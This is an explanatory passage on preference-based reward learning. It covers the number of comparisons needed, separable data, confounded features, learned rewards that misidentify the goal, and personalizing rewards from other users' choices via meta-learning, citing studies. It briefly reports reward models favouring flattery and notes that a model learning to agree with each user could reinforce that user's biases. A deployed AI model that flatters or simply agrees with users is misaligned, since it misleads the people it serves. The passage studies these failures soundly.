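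An agent often needs to know much less than the whole reward. Suppose an assistant has drafted 20 replies and wants to send the one its user likes best. Four yes-or-no answers can separate only 16 possibilities, so it needs at least five answers. If the replies share no structure that lets one comparison predict another, it needs 19 comparisons even from a user who never errs, because every reply except the best has to be rejected at least once. Ranking all 20 would take at least 62 comparisons, since there are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

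Finding a good reply takes fewer comparisons than finding the best one. If the assistant picks five of the 20 replies at random and finds the best of those five, which takes four comparisons, that reply will be among the user's top five about 81% of the time.

Features can also reduce the number of answers needed. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) analyzed the case where each person has an ideal point in a space of features and prefers items closer to it. With n items and d features, the number of rankings this allows grows like n²ᵈ, far below the number of all possible orders when n is large. For 20 replies with two features, their formula gives 17,006 rankings, so the minimum falls from 62 answers to 15, although getting near that minimum requires well-chosen questions.

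This advantage disappears when there are many features. Jamieson and Nowak showed that with d features, every ranking is possible if there are at most d + 1 items. Describing an assistant's 20 replies with 64 features therefore doesn't rule out any ranking in advance. The same is true of linear rewards, because 64 weights are normally enough to give 20 replies any set of scores.

### The region of weights that fit

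For a linear reward, a principal who picks trajectory τ₁ over τ₂ without error shows that

w · (φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)) ≥ 0

where w is the vector of weights and φ is the vector of features. With three weights, this condition cuts the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin and keeps one side. Each further comparison adds another cut. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) calls what remains the feasible set, and every weight vector in it fits the data perfectly. Doubling all the weights doesn't change any of these choices, so only their direction matters.

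With two features, the possible directions form a circle. The first answer rules out half the circle, and the answer to each well-placed question after that halves what is left. After ten answers, the remaining arc is about a third of a degree.

With 64 features, ten such answers also leave about a thousandth of the volume, but a 64-dimensional ball with a thousandth of the volume is still 90% as wide as the original. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that randomly chosen comparisons shrink the ambiguity exponentially on average, but its measure of ambiguity is how many candidate reward functions are left, not how much they differ.

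Ten comparisons involve only ten combinations of the 64 weights, so the weights can change in at least 54 independent ways without affecting the predicted difference in any comparison. The number of comparisons therefore has to grow with the number of weights. With the method from *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, it grows roughly in proportion, even though the method constructs the most useful pair of trajectories each time. Designers often avoid the problem by using a few hand-made features. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is a strong prior about what matters, and they learn a prior from other tasks instead.

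Demonstrations put more constraints on the reward function than single comparisons do. If an optimal principal passes through ten states and has four actions in each, the demonstration implies 30 inequalities, although many may be redundant. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the volume of reward functions still possible after five pieces of feedback in a small environment. Demonstrations left the smallest volume, followed by comparisons, corrections to the robot's path and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest volume, which fits the results of Skalse and colleagues.

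### Why the best-fitting weights are infinite

An agent that allows for errors might look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. With only a few comparisons, such weights usually don't exist. Suppose a user picks the shorter of two replies three times, and the reward has a single feature, which is 1 for a short reply and 0 for a long one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a weight of 1 gives the three choices a joint probability of 0.39, a weight of 2 gives 0.68, and a weight of 4 gives 0.95. A larger weight always fits better, so no finite weight is best.

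Statisticians call such data *separable*, meaning that some set of weights puts the chosen option ahead in every comparison. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, showed what this implies for sports teams. If A beats B and B beats C, the maximum-likelihood estimate is that A is certain to beat C. If A beats both B and C, but B and C never play each other, any probability that B would beat C fits the results equally well.

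A reward with many features can fit almost any small dataset. With 64 weights and 12 comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, some choice of weights reproduces any set of 12 answers, even if the user tossed a coin for each one. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the agent has learned anything.

The training method then determines the answer. Gradient descent adjusts weights in small steps to improve the fit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights converges to the *maximum-margin* solution. Among weight vectors of a given length, this one maximizes the smallest lead of any chosen option over its alternatives. The weights keep growing, so how certain the agent seems depends on when its designers stop training.

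Designers can stop this growth with a prior, or with a *regulariser*, a penalty on large weights. For example, they might give the weight on shortness a normal prior with a mean of zero. If its standard deviation is 1, the most probable weight after the three choices is 0.88, which gives a 71% probability that the user will pick the short reply next time. If the standard deviation is 10, the same three choices give a weight of about 4.2 and a probability of 99%.

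Regularisers of this kind also work for neural networks. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves that its penalty guarantees a finite optimum for any number of examples. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that people usually label each pair of responses only once, so without a regulariser, the fitted difference in reward can grow without limit. A language model trained on that reward then overfits, however strongly its developers penalise departures from the original model.

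The language model that a reward model is built from also acts as a kind of prior. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two small language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings, then used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. Compared with the Gemma version, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher and words about relationships lower. Reducing this difference substantially took about 100,000 comparisons, and even then a third model, Qwen, still differed from both. A dozen choices from one user are unlikely to remove such a bias unless they address it directly.

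### When two features vary together

Now suppose that the short reply was also the more formal one in all three comparisons. One candidate reward gives a weight of 2 to shortness and 0 to formality, and another does the reverse. Both give each choice a probability of 0.88, so the comparisons don't change their relative probabilities. The next pair is a short, informal reply and a long, formal one. The first candidate gives the user a 0.88 probability of picking the short reply, and the second gives 0.12.

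A maximum-margin fit gives formality and shortness equal weight, so it scores these two replies the same. But if the designer measures formality on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the fit gives formality twice the weight of shortness. The long reply then scores 4 and the short one scores 1, so the designer's choice of units determines which reply the assistant sends. A normal prior with the same standard deviation for both weights has the same effect.

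Some of this confounding is due to chance and fades quickly. Suppose a user cares only about length, and 63 other features vary like coin tosses. After three choices, about 16 of them will have consistently matched either the chosen or the rejected reply. After ten choices, the chance that any of them will have done so is only about one in eight, although combinations of features can still fit perfectly. But if the assistant writes all its short replies in a formal style, more choices between its replies won't show whether the user cares about length or formality. It has to write a short, informal reply or a long, formal one and ask the user about that.

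### Rewards that depend on the wrong feature

Confounding can make a learned reward wrong even when there is plenty of data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, simulated three robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They added varying amounts of random noise to an expert's behaviour to produce good and bad trajectories, then used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories for each task. They trained a neural network to predict reward from these labels, then trained a robot on the learned reward.

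| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a small distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because high speed had been slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

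The learned rewards were also higher for these failures than for the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, so the robots' training didn't cause the failures. Accuracy on new pairs did little to reveal the problem, because those pairs had the same correlations. In one test, a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. There may also be less data than it seems. There are exactly 52,326 ways to pair up 324 trajectories, so the network probably saw only a few hundred different examples of behaviour.

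Tien and colleagues greatly improved the reaching robot by removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, from the reward's inputs. This didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant. For scratching, the reward failed until they added a feature that directly showed whether the robot had scratched. Leaving out relevant features also hurt performance. When the network's inputs didn't include the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it, and succeeded only 4% of the time.

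Reward models for language have similar faults. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people 39% of the time. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's choices.

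The training data probably contributed to this. When only one of two answers in the data contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, so the format was a useful clue to quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, but this only reduced disagreement from 39% to 33%. Removing a feature's influence can also do harm, because people sometimes want that feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two ways of reducing a reward model's reliance on length lowered its overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

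### When pairwise data fit a single reward

So far, the comparisons have come from a principal with a reward of the assumed form. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, started from the data and asked when any Bradley-Terry reward could reproduce them. For each prompt, there must be a positive number h(y) for every response y such that

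(how often y beats y′) / (how often y′ beats y) = h(y) / h(y′)

The reward is then the logarithm of h, so odds have to multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no Bradley-Terry reward can match all three figures.

The condition always holds if the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. In that case, the learned reward is

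r(y) = log (share of y among winners / share of y among losers)

A response scores highly if it is common among winners and rare among losers. This may not hold if someone creates each winner by editing the loser, because the two are then closely related.

When no Bradley-Terry model fits the data, training finds the model whose predictions are closest on average, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. More data won't remove the remaining error. In simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley-Terry model fitted the data and 6.6 when none did.

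### Margin and connectivity

Even if a suitable reward exists, an agent has to learn it from a finite sample. Pukdee and colleagues show that its accuracy depends on two properties. The *margin* of a pair is the difference between the true rewards of its two responses, and an agent ranks the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the margin. The *connectivity* of the data measures how well the compared pairs reveal differences that matter in later use. For any two candidate rewards, the amount they disagree on the compared pairs can be divided by the amount they disagree on the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take.

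In the example with short and formal replies, connectivity is zero because the two candidates agree on all three comparisons and disagree on the next one. With 64 linear weights and only 12 comparisons, connectivity is also zero if the test responses vary in every feature, because some changes to the weights don't affect any of the 12 comparisons.

With high probability, for any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D·C / (k² · connectivity)

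where D is a constant and C is a term that grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with more data. When connectivity is near zero, the last term is enormous and the bound guarantees nothing. The agent may still do well if its prior happens to favour the right candidate.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, then tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

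| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a collection of preferences from online discussions, did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, perhaps because those two concentrate on safety and resemble the test less. However, PKU-SafeRLHF matched HH-RLHF's accuracy with about a quarter of its connectivity. Four datasets are too few to show how closely accuracy is related to margin size or connectivity.

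### How the choice of responses changes the reward

Developers often create comparisons by *best-of-N sampling*. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developers pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what reward this produces. In the simplest case, the losing response is a separate random sample. If there are many possible responses and none is very common, their formula reduces to approximately

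r(y) = (N − 1) · log F(y) + constant

where F(y) is the share of the model's responses that the judge rates no higher than y. The learned reward puts responses in the right order, but the sizes of the differences come from the sampling. The best response beats the median one by 0.7 when N is 2, by 2.1 when N is 4 and by 10.4 when N is 16, even though the judge's taste is the same. The formula also contains no information about whether the best response is slightly better than the median or vastly better.

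In practice, the loser usually comes from the same N responses and is either a random one or the worst. The winner then always has the higher true reward, so the data are separable and the weights can grow without limit. If the designers cap the size of the rewards, the result approaches that of the simpler case as N increases.

A larger N widens the margins but reduces connectivity, because nearly every comparison involves a top response. In simulations, a larger N gave better accuracy with few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons an N of 2 beat an N of 8 by up to ten percentage points. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with an N of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with an N of 2. A larger N never did worse in that test, but its advantage disappeared as the data grew.

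The model that writes the responses also matters, because the margin between two responses grows faster with N when many of the model's other responses fall between them in quality. In a test on safety data, adding more low-scoring responses to the pool improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it. The useful comparisons in that test were between harmful and acceptable responses, and a pool of excellent responses contains few that fall between those two levels.

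Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when human labels are scarce, partly because they count finding the best of N as at most log₂N comparisons. But log₂N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which requires N − 1 comparisons. Finding the best of 16 therefore takes 15 comparisons, and doing so for 2,048 sets takes 30,720, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with an N of 2. The advice makes sense if a person can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as they might with pictures. With long replies, keeping only the winner and one loser discards most of the evidence from the user's 15 comparisons.

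## Learning from earlier tasks and other users what rewards to expect

An agent that has only ten answers from a new principal may have millions from earlier ones. The earlier answers show which reward functions people tend to have, though not which one the new principal has, and the agent can use its ten answers to choose among them. In robotics the earlier data usually come from other tasks, while for language models they come from other users.

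Suppose the maker of the delivery robot has records from 100 earlier households. Forty minded about both grass and flower beds, forty minded about neither, ten minded only about grass and ten only about flower beds. A new household picks route 1, which avoids the grass. As before, this raises the probability that it minds about grass from 0.5 to 0.88. Given the records, the same choice is also evidence about flower beds, although neither route goes near one:

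P(minds about flower beds) = 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.73

Of the households that minded about grass, a share of 0.8 also minded about flower beds, compared with 0.2 of the other households. A robot that treated the two preferences as unrelated would have kept its estimate at 0.5. More choices between the same routes can raise the robot's estimate to 0.8 but no further, because one in five households that minded about grass did not mind about flower beds.

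Records can also set the robot's prior about lava. If 95 of the 100 households avoided it, the robot starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the new household does too, and choices between routes without lava don't change those odds. This assumes that the new household resembles the others, which is usually reasonable but sometimes wrong.

*Meta-learning* means training on many tasks so that an agent can learn a new one from a few examples. It produces a prior of this kind. The prior may be a neural network's starting weights or a small set of numbers that describes each task or user, and it is often not an explicit list of probabilities.

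### Meta-inverse reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues' 2019 work on learning a prior over intent used a neural network that took images as input as the reward function. The network has far more weights than a few demonstrations can determine, so the reward it learns depends heavily on its starting weights. Xu and colleagues looked for starting weights θ from which a little training on a few demonstrations would give a good reward for any task of the same kind.

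Training has two levels. The inner update takes one task and adapts the weights to a few of its demonstrations:

φ = θ − α · (gradient of the loss on those demonstrations)

The loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model, and α sets the size of the step. The outer update then measures the loss of φ on *other* demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ to make that loss smaller:

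choose θ to minimise the sum, over all training tasks, of the test loss of φ

The outer update evaluates θ only after the inner update has adapted it, so θ itself can be a poor reward for every task.

A reward with two parameters shows why this differs from fitting all the earlier tasks at once. Let the weight on grass be u × v, and suppose the correct weight was +1 in half the earlier tasks and −1 in the other half. The best single weight across those tasks is 0, which u = 0, v = 0 gives. But a gradient step changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u, so from this point neither parameter ever moves. Starting from u = 0, v = 1 also gives a weight of 0, but with a squared-error loss and a step size of 1, a single step takes the weight to +1 or −1, whichever is correct for the new task. Both starting points have the same average loss before that step, so training on the average doesn't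 distinguish them, whereas the outer update strongly favors the second.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two families of tasks. In SpriteWorld, an agent crosses a map seen from above to reach a target object, avoiding two other objects and keeping to dirt where it can. The three objects came from a set of 100, which allows 161,700 combinations. The learner saw demonstrations on one map and was tested on another with the same objects in new places, so it could not succeed by memorising a route. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the meta-trained reward lost much less value than the alternatives, even with objects that had never appeared in training. By 20 demonstrations, a network trained from random weights had caught up.

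The other family of tasks was set in simulated houses, and the reward network received views of the rooms from the agent's position. In some tasks, the agent had to go to an object or room. In harder ones, it had to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. There were 1,004 training tasks. The table gives success rates on new tasks after five demonstrations.

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Navigation, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
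|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained start | 52% | 91% | 56% | 91% |
| Random start | 42% | 88% | 48% | 90% |
| Start from the average of earlier tasks | 37% | 84% | 38% | 90% |
| Meta-trained start, no adaptation | 6% | 35% | 4% | 35% |
| Copying the expert's actions | 0.4% | 8% | 4% | 12% |

Training on earlier tasks improved results by about ten points on the carrying tasks and very little on navigation. Starting from the average of the earlier tasks was worse than a random start, as the two-number example would suggest. The random start did well partly because the learner could use every view of the house, about 2,258 images on average, to work out what matters. The paper reports overall success rates of 77% and 83% for the meta-trained reward, but these don't match its figures for the separate types of task, which would give about 72% and 80% with the mix of tasks that the other rows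 imply.

Starting from θ and taking only a few steps keeps the learned reward close to θ, much as a prior would. For a linear model with a quadratic loss, stopping early is exactly equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on θ, whose width depends on the size and number of steps. The analogy is only rough for a deep network, but it explains why the number of steps matters, because each step moves the reward further from earlier tasks and towards the new evidence. The researchers trained with one inner step but found that up to 20 helped on new tasks.

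The method takes a lot of computation because every inner update requires solving a planning problem under the current reward, and the outer update has to differentiate through the solution. It also requires a known model of how actions change the state, which limits it to small environments.

### Inferring a short code for the task

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that adapts to a new task without retraining the reward function. One network converts a single demonstration into a short list of numbers, the task code. Another network takes a state, an action and the code, and returns a reward. If the tasks differ in where a robot should push a mug, the code comes to represent the destination. The training demonstrations don't need task labels, and the learner doesn't need to know the dynamics in advance.

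The reward network could ignore the code and learn one average reward for everything. To prevent this, the training objective includes a term that measures how well the first network can recover the code from the behaviour the reward produces. A reward that led to the same behaviour for every code would score badly on this term.

When the new task took place in the usual environment, inferring a reward had no clear advantage over imitation methods that used a similar code. In a maze where the expert's return was −5.2, for example, reward inference scored −7.4 and two imitation methods scored −6.7 and −7.7. The researchers then gave a demonstration and moved the barrier to the other side of the maze. The imitation policies all scored about −29 because they still headed for the old gap, while a new policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0. In a similar test, the researchers disabled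 the front legs of a four-legged robot. The policy trained on the inferred reward scored 153, compared with 331 for the expert, and all the imitation policies scored below zero.

The policy that Yu and colleagues had trained alongside the reward also failed in the changed maze, so the advantage came from the reward. This is good evidence, from two simulated cases, that rewards transfer better than behaviour. The agent still had to practise in the changed environment, but it did not need a second demonstration.

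Comparisons can also identify a task code. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a network learns to predict which of two trajectories a principal with a given code would prefer. For a new task, the agent draws a pool of candidate codes, asks ten questions and keeps the code that contradicts the fewest answers.

In the main experiments each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong, so about two of the ten were wrong on average. If up to two may be wrong, each set of correct answers could turn into any of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns, so ten questions can reliably distinguish at most 1,024 / 56 ≈ 18 such sets. This was workable because the tasks differed only in something simple, such as the direction or speed at which a simulated animal should run. In a small trial with human answers, about 6% of which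 were wrong, the method did better than with simulated answers.

### Pre-training a robot's reward on other tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) applied the two-level training to comparisons between short clips of robot behaviour. They wanted to reduce the number of comparisons people have to make for each new task, which was then too large to be practical. PEBBLE, the earlier method they compared with, had used up to 50,000 comparisons for a single task in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks.

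They pre-trained the reward on ten of these tasks and tested it on six others, including opening a drawer and closing a window. Depending on the task, the new method received between 200 and 2,500 comparisons, a twentieth of what PEBBLE had used. It succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks, and on five of the six it eventually matched a robot trained directly on the true reward. Halving the new method's comparisons made little difference on three tasks. PEBBLE learned nothing useful when given the same reduced budget of a twentieth.

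The saving applies only to the new task. Pre-training covered 25 variations of each of the ten jobs, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. A program generated the answers from the known true rewards. This is easy in a simulator, but someone must first write the 250 reward functions.

As a robot improves, its clips change, so later answers concern different behaviour from earlier ones. Whenever new answers arrived, Hejna and Sadigh therefore reset the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapted it to all the answers so far. A version that continued from its latest weights did worse, though it generally still beat PEBBLE.

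The new method needed few enough answers that people could provide them. One expert taught the robot to close a window with 64 answers in about 45 minutes and to close a door with 100 answers in about an hour, including the robot's training time. PEBBLE couldn't learn the window task from the same person. The expert also found the new method's questions easier, because the pre-trained reward led the arm to handle objects from early on, so the expert could compare an open window with a closed one instead of two slightly different arm positions. Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, taught a simpler reaching task with 48 answers each. The new method did better for all four users, but its performance began to drop when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true goal.

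In trials on a real robot arm, the answers were again artificial and the robot learned its policies in simulation. The arm had to reach a target point or push a block to it. It finished 6 cm from the target on average in both reaching tests, compared with 11 and 13 cm for PEBBLE. In the pushing tests, the block ended 19 and 6 cm away, compared with 28 and 17 cm. These are clear improvements, but the researchers had defined success as within 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing, so the average result missed the threshold in all four tests.

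### Users as mixtures of shared rewards

A language-model assistant has no 250 earlier tasks, but it may have thousands of earlier users. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same few *base rewards*:

r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λⱼφⱼ(x, y)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response and each φ is a base reward. All users share the same base rewards, and only the weights λ differ between them. The model has the same form as the robot's features and weights, except that a neural network learns the features from other people's choices. For a new user, perhaps six weights have to be estimated, whereas a separate neural-network reward model for each user would have hundreds of millions.

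Suppose one base reward scores replies 0 or 1 for brevity and another does the same for formality. The assistant first offers a new user a short, formal reply and a long, informal one, and then a short, informal reply and a long, formal one. If the user picks the short reply both times, one chosen reply is formal and the other informal, so the choices suggest a preference for brevity. If each weight has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable weights are 0.67 for brevity and 0 for formality. For a user who picked the formal reply both times, they would be 0 for brevity and 0.67 for formality.

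The assistant can apply these weights to any topic, because the network can score any reply on both qualities. After two answers, the estimate is still weak and gives a 66% chance that the first user will pick the shorter of two replies that differ only in length. After ten answers of the same kind, five to each question, the weight on brevity is 1.6 and the chance rises to 84%.

Learning the base rewards themselves is harder. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training data in a grid with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses and a 1 or 0 for each choice. They look for user weights and base rewards whose products reproduce the grid. Many solutions work equally well, since doubling a base reward and halving everyone's weight on it leaves their product unchanged, and the base rewards can also be mixed in other ways. To deal with this, they start from a standard matrix decomposition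 of the grid and penalise large user weights. Without these two steps, results varied much more between training runs.

The grid also needs many users to judge the same pairs. Few public datasets provide this, so the researchers simulated users with language models. In one dataset, each of 84 simulated users had two traits, such as a taste for concise answers. After 5 choices from a new simulated user, another language model judged that the personalised responses beat the ordinary ones 77% of the time. This rose to 83% after 10 choices and 85% after 20. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many choices to do as well. The researchers concluded that 10 to 20 well-chosen questions are enough to infer a new user's preferences.

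They then recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 15 more to test it. In the test, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The base rewards came from the simulated users, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each volunteer's own weights, because selecting or rewriting a response with any sensible reward might improve it. A response personalised for a different volunteer would have been a useful control.

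### Learning where to start with a new user

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced *Meta Reward Modeling*, a method for language models that uses the two-level training from robotics. It treats each user as a task. The reward is again a weighted mix of base rewards, with only two in most experiments. The inner update starts from shared weights w₀ and adapts them to some of a user's choices. The outer update improves both w₀ and the base rewards, based on how well the adapted weights predict the user's other choices. It gives more influence to users whose choices the adapted model predicts worst, so that training doesn't concentrate on people with common tastes.

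The tests used two datasets of choices made by real people. PRISM contains conversations between language models and participants with widely differing views, and 1,287 participants had enough data. In the other dataset, 40 people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Cai and colleagues kept half the people in each dataset out of training. The model adapted to each of those people using about three conversations in PRISM, or 50 choices between summaries.

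| Method | Accuracy for new PRISM users | Accuracy for new Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward for everybody | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRe, a factorised reward without meta-learning | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same inputs | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer inputs | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The best earlier personalised methods reached 64.5% on PRISM and 68.6% on Reddit, so the reported gain was about one percentage point. About half of that came from using a newer pretrained model to supply the inputs. When the new method used the same inputs as the others, the gain was 0.4 points on both datasets.

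These results are much weaker than those with simulated users. On PRISM's prompts with simulated judgements, Shenfeld and colleagues found that ten choices raised the win rate of personalised responses to 80%. With the participants' own choices, LoRe did worse than a reward that ignores who the user is. PerSPL's three-point gain from 12 choices in Chatbot Arena was also small. The two PRISM studies measured different things, but simulated users do have fixed, distinct traits that influence every answer. Real people agree about much of what makes a response good, and differ in ways that three conversations may not reveal.

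Average accuracy can also hide users for whom the method fails. Among new PRISM users, the tenth with the lowest accuracy averaged 38%, which is worse than guessing. Giving hard users no extra influence in training lowered this only slightly, to 37%. Part of the low figure must be bad luck, because the researchers identified these users by their test scores. If every user's true accuracy were 65% and each had ten test choices, the lowest tenth would still average about 37%. Telling which users are really hard to predict would require a longer test for each.

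### Showing a language model the user's past choices

A language model can also adapt without changing its weights, by reading a user's earlier choices before it responds. Ordinary models do this to some extent, but *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains one specifically for it. In each training step, the model reads several choices from one user and learns to favour the response that user preferred for a new prompt. A response's reward is implied by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did, rather than given as a separate score. This idea comes from direct preference optimisation.

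This requires many users who each make many choices, so the researchers generated more than a million choices with language models. The simulated users had to be consistent, but a description such as "a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals" leaves most questions open, so a model playing this person might pick a vegan recipe in one answer and a steakhouse in the next. Whenever the description didn't settle a choice, the researchers picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description to justify it. The simulated users went from being about as consistent as someone who gives the same answer two-thirds of the time to being as consistent as someone who does so closer to 97% of the time.

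In a test on film and book reviews, users wanted either positive or negative reviews, and either long or short ones. Another model judged the responses. Given four of a user's past choices, the trained model beat the original Llama 3.2 3B in 78% of comparisons for the kinds of users it had trained on, and in 71% for users who combined the traits in new ways. With eight choices, it won 80% and 74% of comparisons, respectively. For 1,500 simulated users with varied backgrounds who asked everyday questions, it won 83% of the time.

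Singh and colleagues also had the model write a description of the user from their past choices, then use it to write the response. This raised the last figure to 90%, about the same as for a model given the user's true description. The model learned to write these descriptions by comparing its attempts with the true ones, which exist only for simulated users.

The gains were smaller with real people. Fifty participants from several continents made some choices, then compared personalised responses with others on 11 questions. They preferred the personalised response to the original model's 68% of the time, and to that of a model trained to imitate the simulated responses 72% of the time. The questions covered topics such as hobbies and travel, where tastes plainly differ and a wrong guess does little harm. The researchers left out political and moral questions, partly because a model that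 learns to agree with each user could reinforce that user's biases.

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLUS, a method for training a model to summarise users without true descriptions of them to learn from. The model summarises what a user has said and chosen, and a reward model takes the summary and predicts the user's preferences. The two are trained together, so the first learns to write summaries that make the second more accurate. The reward model's accuracy was 11–77% higher than that of a standard Bradley-Terry model. For new users and topics, it improved on the best earlier personalised reward model by 25%. When GPT-4 was given the summaries, its responses won 72% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default ones.

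Users can read and correct a summary, which is a practical advantage over a list of weights. For example, if a user chose formal answers only because they were shorter, the summary may wrongly list formality as a preference. The user can correct that in one sentence, while a dozen more choices might not resolve it.

### When a new task or user is unlike the earlier ones

A prior learned from earlier tasks or users does harm when a new task or user doesn't fit it. Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better than adapting when a task is very different from the training tasks. They saw a mild case of this when people taught the robot to close a door. An arm can close a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE, which had no prior, made progress that way. Pre-training on other tasks had made the reward favour grasping a handle first, which made an easy task harder.

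When the prior comes from other users, the damage depends on the prior's shape as well as its average. Suppose 95% of earlier users had a weight of +1 on brevity and 5% had a weight of −1, and a new user belongs to the 5%. An agent whose prior includes both types starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the user likes short replies. Each time the user picks a long reply over a short one, the odds fall by a factor of 2.72, so after three such choices they slightly favor a preference for long replies.

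Suppose the agent instead describes the same earlier users with a single normal distribution. Their mean weight is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the agent treats a weight of −1, more than four standard deviations from the mean, as extremely unlikely. The user has to pick the long reply ten times in a row before the most probable weight falls below zero. Because this user also picks the short reply about 27% of the time, correcting the agent takes about 22 answers on average, compared with six or seven if it models the two types. During those 22 answers, the agent would have served this user better without any data from other users.

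Methods that adapt from one shared starting point behave roughly like the normal prior, so they do worst on small groups whose tastes are the opposite of everyone else's. Larger steps from that point would help these users, but would also make the agent overfit to noise in everyone else's first few choices. A model that takes past choices as input can in principle represent separate types of user, if its training data included such users. If language models simulated all the training users, the types will be limited to those the language models generated.

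### How much the earlier users must differ

More earlier users are of little help if they all care about the same things. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studied how varied they need to be when each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared base rewards, and both the weights and the base rewards have to come from data. Suppose an agent has learned the base rewards with some error, and let g be the size of that error for each of them on a particular response. A user with weights λ gives evidence of the error only if it changes that user's reward, so the useful quantity is

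average over users of (λ · g)²

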